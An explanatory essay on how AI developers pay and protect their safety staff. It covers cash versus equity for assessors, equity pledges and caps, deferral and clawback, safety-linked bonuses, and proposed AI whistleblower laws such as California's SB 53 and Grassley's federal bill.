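In 2024 a writer on LessWrong proposed that AI companies use cash instead of equity to pay the people who judge whether models are safe. Assessors who hold shares could lose huge sums by warning that a model is dangerous, because the shares would probably fall if the company stopped building and releasing models. An assessor on a fixed salary would have less reason to read an ambiguous test result as reassuring.

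Paying assessors in cash instead of stock could be affordable. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Replacing that with cash for 100 assessors would cost $150 million a year, or 2.5% of its spending on stock-based pay. Startups usually pay in shares because they lack cash, but Anthropic raised more than $90 billion when it listed.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had suggested something similar, said the strongest objection he knew of was that a warning is more convincing if it costs the speaker money, so assessors should have as much to lose as everyone else. On this view, they should also be ordinary employees, because colleagues are more likely to respect a costly decision from one of their own than from a separate group of safety people.

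The first part of this objection involves a trade-off between believable warnings and missed dangers. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. Assessors paid in cash flag 90 of those and 90 of the 900 safe ones, so half of their warnings are right. Assessors with shares flag a model only when they are nearly certain it is dangerous, so they flag 50 dangerous models and nine safe ones. About 85% of their warnings are right, but they miss 50 dangerous models instead of 10. In this example, paying in shares is better only if managers would ignore the cash-paid assessors' warnings.

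Another commenter replied that a company should estimate the risk objectively and then follow rules it had set in advance, so an assessor's loyalty or sacrifice shouldn't matter. Greenblatt agreed that this would be ideal but didn't expect companies to do it. He thought the case for equity would be fairly good if all assessors were incorruptible altruists, but concluded that, given how AI companies work, they should pay assessors in cash.

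Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, had to decide whether to accept equity when he joined Anthropic in 2025. He wrote that equity could bias his judgement, and that even if it didn't, what was best for him as a shareholder might not be best for the world. But he also cared about having money to donate, his own freedom and security, and helping his family. He decided to accept the equity for now, keep thinking about it, and give it up later if his role or his view of the risks changed.

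Carlsmith also warned that if safety staff voluntarily gave up equity and received nothing in return, their jobs would pay much less than jobs making models more capable, and some good researchers would choose those jobs instead. Paying safety staff the equity's value in cash would close the gap at the time of the grant, but it would reopen if the shares later rose tenfold.

Companies would also have to decide who counts as an assessor. The executives who approve a release usually own the most shares, and a researcher who moves into safety testing may already hold shares worth millions of dollars. A rule that covered only new share grants to junior testers would leave the largest conflicts of interest in place.

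Paying safety assessors in cash instead of shares would remove one reason for them to stay quiet, but they could still fear for their jobs. Auditors face a similar conflict. They can't own shares in a client, but the client still pays their firm, and Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts under those conditions. No study has compared safety decisions by assessors paid in cash and in shares, so the proposal relies on reasoning and on what is known about conflicts of interest in other professions.

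### Donating equity

An employee who plans to give her shares away has less personal wealth at stake, but she may still want the price to rise. If an Anthropic founder has $20 billion of shares and has pledged 80% of them to charity, a 10% fall in the price would cost the founder $400 million and the charities $1.6 billion. A founder who cares as much about the charities as about personal wealth has the same conflict as before the pledge.

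A pledge could even make someone more willing to take risks. Most people are cautious with their own wealth, but an extra million dollars may do almost as much good for a large charity as the previous million. A donor who thinks this way would judge a gamble by its average result, as a well-diversified investor would, and might accept the release.

Carlsmith thought that people who share his altruistic aims should probably be glad that some Anthropic staff had kept their equity, depending on how much they donated and to whom. This is a reasonable defence of holding shares, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. An employee who hopes to fund AI safety research with her shares has a respectable reason to want the company to grow, which may make any bias harder to notice.

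Donating shares is a better remedy when the gift is irrevocable and the charity sells them at once, because neither the donor nor the charity then gains from a rise in the price. Lock-ups and limits on private sales can prevent that sale for years. Staff at Anthropic have already donated equity under the company's matching scheme, but there is no evidence on whether donors make safer decisions.

### Capping or conditioning the payout

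OpenAI tried to weaken the profit motive by capping the returns on equity for both investors and employees. Its early investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) argues that such caps are a weak safeguard. A large technology company may invest mainly to gain early access to models or to sell computing power, so a cap on its returns hardly affects its motives. Startups also depend on the chance of very large gains to attract staff whom they can't afford to pay fully in cash.

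Weiss adds that caps can make shareholders less willing to support safety work. Suppose an employee's stake is worth $10 million, and a year of extra safety work would leave it worth either $8 million or $16 million, with equal probability. The average is $12 million, so the work is attractive. If the stake is capped at $12 million, the average falls to $10 million and she gains nothing on average. But the cap would make a reckless release with the same range of outcomes equally unattractive, so it doesn't favour either choice in general.

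Caps of 100 times an investment were also too high to affect most decisions. Microsoft's $13 billion would have had to grow to $1.3 trillion before such a cap applied. OpenAI dropped its cap and moved to ordinary shares in its 2025 reorganisation, which shows that a company can abandon a cap once it becomes inconvenient. We can't tell from OpenAI's case what a low cap would have done.

A more radical idea from the LessWrong discussion is "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. Ordinary shares already pay nothing if AI kills everyone, so the two would differ in less extreme cases, where a company makes a large profit while others bear the harm. Staff would also have less reason to race other companies if the payment depended on how the world fared rather than on which company succeeded.

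Someone would have to judge, perhaps decades later, whether AI had turned out well. Staff would have very little influence on that outcome, so the 1/N problem would be severe. They might also prefer a rival's offer of shares they could sell next year. One commenter suggested paying assessors nothing until they were proved right, then giving them a huge prize. Another replied that this would exclude capable people without savings and make the rest easier to influence. Nobody has tried either scheme.

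### Deferral and clawback

Banks have the most experience with deferring pay. After the 2008 crisis, regulators in Britain and the European Union required banks to defer a large part of senior staff's bonuses for several years. Since 2015, British banks have also had to be able to reclaim a paid bonus for at least seven years after awarding it. Under these rules, a banker has less to gain from a loan that earns a bonus this year but fails three years later.

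Anya Kleymenova and Irem Tuna found in 2021 that British banks took less risk after the country began regulating pay, although their chief executives became more likely to leave. Regulators were tightening other banking rules in the same years, so the effect of the pay rules is hard to isolate. In 2025 Britain cut the deferral period for the most senior bankers' bonuses from eight years to four, partly to help its banks compete for staff.

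Deferral alone isn't enough, as the failure of Lehman Brothers showed. Clawback is most useful when the company survives and can show who was responsible. Wells Fargo, for example, cancelled or took back about $69 million of former chief executive John Stumpf's pay after staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. After an AI disaster, it may be unclear whose decision caused the harm, and no clawback can recover more than the person was paid.

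Ordinary equity at AI developers vests over about four years, while some harms may appear much later. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, rejects much longer vesting as infeasible because it would deter recruits. Competition has instead pushed towards earlier vesting, and OpenAI no longer makes new staff wait six months for their first shares.

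Longer vesting would also give an employee more to lose if the company dismissed her for raising a warning. With a holding period instead, she would own the shares outright and keep them after dismissal, but couldn't sell them for, say, five years. The experiment by Rose and colleagues on restricted stock gives some support to holding periods. A clawback would also need limits to protect employees who raise warnings. OpenAI's exit agreements showed how a company can threaten to take back equity from critics rather than wrongdoers.

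### Pay tied to safety

A company could instead make the size of a grant depend on its safety record. Many executives receive performance share units, which deliver more or fewer shares after about three years depending on whether they meet targets. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses using these units at AI developers, with more shares if the company meets safety goals and avoids accidents. Microsoft similarly tied part of its senior leaders' pay to progress on computer security in 2024, after several serious breaches.

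Staff whose pay depends on a safety metric have a reason to improve it whether or not anyone becomes safer. A team rewarded for how often a model refuses harmful requests could train it on requests similar to those in the test, leaving it easy to trick in other ways. BP similarly drew false confidence from its falling injury rate.

Rewarding staff for having no incidents may be worse, because it gives them a reason to hide incidents. Suppose each of 50 engineers will receive a $200,000 bonus if the team records no serious incident this year. An engineer who finds one in December would lose her own bonus by recording it and cost her colleagues a total of $9.8 million, and they would probably resent her. A bonus for finding and reporting faults would avoid this, although staff might then report trivial ones.

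The people who set the targets may also make them easy to meet. The chapter cites research by Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett, who found that executives nearly always met the environmental and social goals in their pay plans. It suggests that an outside body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be the most trustworthy judge, because a board that drifted from its mission could manipulate the measures. The trustees have no financial stake in the result, but they would depend on the company for much of their information.

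Safety-linked pay seems most promising for routine work with clear results, such as fixing known security faults on time. It seems less suited to preventing rare disasters, because whoever judges safety performance can learn very little from three years without one.

### Legal protection for people who warn

Changing what employees own does little for someone who fears dismissal, so other reformers want to make dissent safer. Before 2026, the most important protection for staff at AI developers was a general California law that covers reports of illegal conduct. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies that law's largest gap, which is that conduct may seriously endanger the public without being illegal.

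California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some of these dangers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the law protects safety warnings only about catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing critical safety risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer outside the safety team who found a danger might therefore have no protection under this law.

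The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors anywhere in the country. It would cover reports of a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. These reports could go to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a manager with authority to act.

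A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and sue if there was no final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, along with twice her lost pay, interest, damages and legal costs. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes the bill as better than SB 53 because it covers more people and more kinds of disclosure while protecting companies' legitimate interests, such as trade secrets.

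The bill has six co-sponsors from both parties but has seen no action since its referral to a Senate committee in May 2025, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved their own version by mid-October. The protections will become law this way only if the final text that both chambers pass includes them.

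Congress could also weaken existing protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If the override included SB 53's protections, staff would depend on any protections the federal law provided instead.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support Grassley's bill but suggest changes in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*. They object to the bill's condition that the company must have failed to respond appropriately, because an employer could cite even a superficial response as a defence. They also want the bill to cover outside evaluators whom the developer doesn't pay, and workers whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer.

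Employees can also struggle to prove why they were dismissed. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show otherwise. California already has such a rule for some claims. The proposed rule could make a company hesitate to dismiss someone even when it has a good reason, but only for 90 days after a report, and the company could still defend itself with evidence.

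### Equity, silence and rewards

The federal bill doesn't mention equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. They think the bill probably covers vested shares that a company takes away, but courts have disagreed about unvested shares, and one recent ruling held that stock options are not wages.

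Suppose a researcher earns a salary of $300,000, and $1 million of her shares vest each year. The company dismisses her for making a protected report, and she wins her case two years later. Double back pay on her salary alone would be $1.2 million, less than the $2 million of shares she missed. If the doubling also covered her shares, she would receive $5.2 million. Gitau and colleagues would explicitly add equity to the bill, to compensate people fully and to make retaliation costly enough for a rich company to notice.

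Even that remedy is available only after someone has spoken up. Under the bill, a company couldn't enforce a confidentiality agreement against a protected report, but it could still ask staff to sign one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that broad agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are. American securities law deals with this by making the agreement itself an offence. Under Rule 21F-17, the Securities and Exchange Commission can punish a company for impeding reports to the commission even if nobody stayed silent. One recent penalty was $18 million.

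Sayidali and colleagues want a similar rule for AI, along with a provision that makes taking back equity unlawful retaliation. SB 53 already bars developers from using contracts to prevent the reports it protects. These bans would cover only reports through approved channels, so a company could still forbid employees from publishing its security flaws. This limit addresses the usual objection that AI developers have secrets worth protecting, including some that criminals could use.

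This also means such bans might not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to promise OpenAI that he would never criticise it publicly. Gitau and colleagues would protect public warnings if official channels had failed or were futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent. An employee could misjudge any of these conditions and reveal something harmful. A narrower rule could forbid companies from making vested equity depend on silence about safety, but leave ordinary confidentiality rules in place. OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel vested equity in 2024 and has continued to attract staff and investors since.

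Protection from retaliation doesn't compensate whistleblowers for the money they lose when the share price falls, but rewards could. Rewards have increased reporting of fraud, but the federal AI bill doesn't include any. Most reward schemes pay a share of the penalty, and penalties for unsafe AI are small or absent. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower who received the 10% to 30% share that the Securities and Exchange Commission pays would get at most $300,000 per violation. An Anthropic employee with the average holding at the listing would lose more than that if the shares fell by 0.7%.

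Gitau and colleagues suggest letting a whistleblower's shares vest early, which would scale the reward to what she had at stake. But the reward would be shares in the company she had just reported, so the more serious the problem, the less they might be worth. Early vesting would also give nothing to someone whose shares had already vested. A fixed cash reward would avoid both problems, though someone would have to fund it and decide which warnings deserved it when no law had been broken.

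### Whether staff should have more power

Reformers also disagree about whether staff should have more say in what their company does. In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described "amoral drift", in which listed companies gradually give up social aims. A shareholder who dislikes pollution may still sell to a bidder who plans to pollute, because one person's shares won't decide the outcome. Managers who fear such a bid may pollute before it comes, to raise the share price.

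*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies this idea to Anthropic and OpenAI. It argues that the companies guarded against the wrong people by limiting the power of outside investors while giving large stakes to staff and suppliers of computing power. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profits as shareholders do and can also cripple the company by leaving. It suggests, while calling this speculation, that the desire for profit drove the staff revolt over Sam Altman's dismissal.

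The chapter assumes that equity makes staff more willing to take risks than a salary would, but studies of listed companies link staff shares, though not options, to lower firm risk. Its point about staff leverage is stronger. Employees whom a company can't replace have power over its board, and large stakes give them a financial reason to use it.

Weiss reaches a similar conclusion about outsiders who are supposed to protect the public, such as Anthropic's trustees. Investors, founders and suppliers can pressure them by controlling money, computing power or knowledge. Even well-meaning outsiders may give in if the company would otherwise fail. They may also miss dangers that insiders would recognise, because they know less about the technology.

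One of the better arguments for giving staff more votes is that engineers often know about a fault before any trustee does. Staff already have informal power. OpenAI's staff used it when they threatened to resign together, but that would be a clumsy way to delay one model. A formal vote would let staff use their power before a crisis, and a secret ballot would make it safer to disagree with managers.

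Staff might vote in their own financial interest. Votes in proportion to shares would increase this risk by giving the most power to those with the most to lose from a delay. One vote per person would be better, and staff wouldn't need shares to vote. German workers, for example, elect directors without owning any of the company. In Britain, trade unions can appoint safety representatives with a legal right to inspect the workplace and investigate complaints.

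An AI developer could let staff elect similar representatives, with access to test results and the power to briefly delay a release while the board or an outside evaluator reviewed it. This would give a vote to the people most likely to notice a danger, and the whole workforce would not have to approve each release. Representatives who owned shares would still have a conflict of interest, so the company might pay them in cash. The studies of worker participation and injuries offer some support for giving staff this kind of authority, but no AI developer is known to have tried it.

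Any company that adopts such rules may lose some people and investors to rivals with fewer rules. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* therefore argues that the public shouldn't rely on companies' private arrangements if AI poses a serious threat. Anthropic's listing suggests that investors will accept an unusual structure when they expect large profits, but Anthropic did not cap staff equity. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce the advantage of avoiding it, at least in countries that enforced it.
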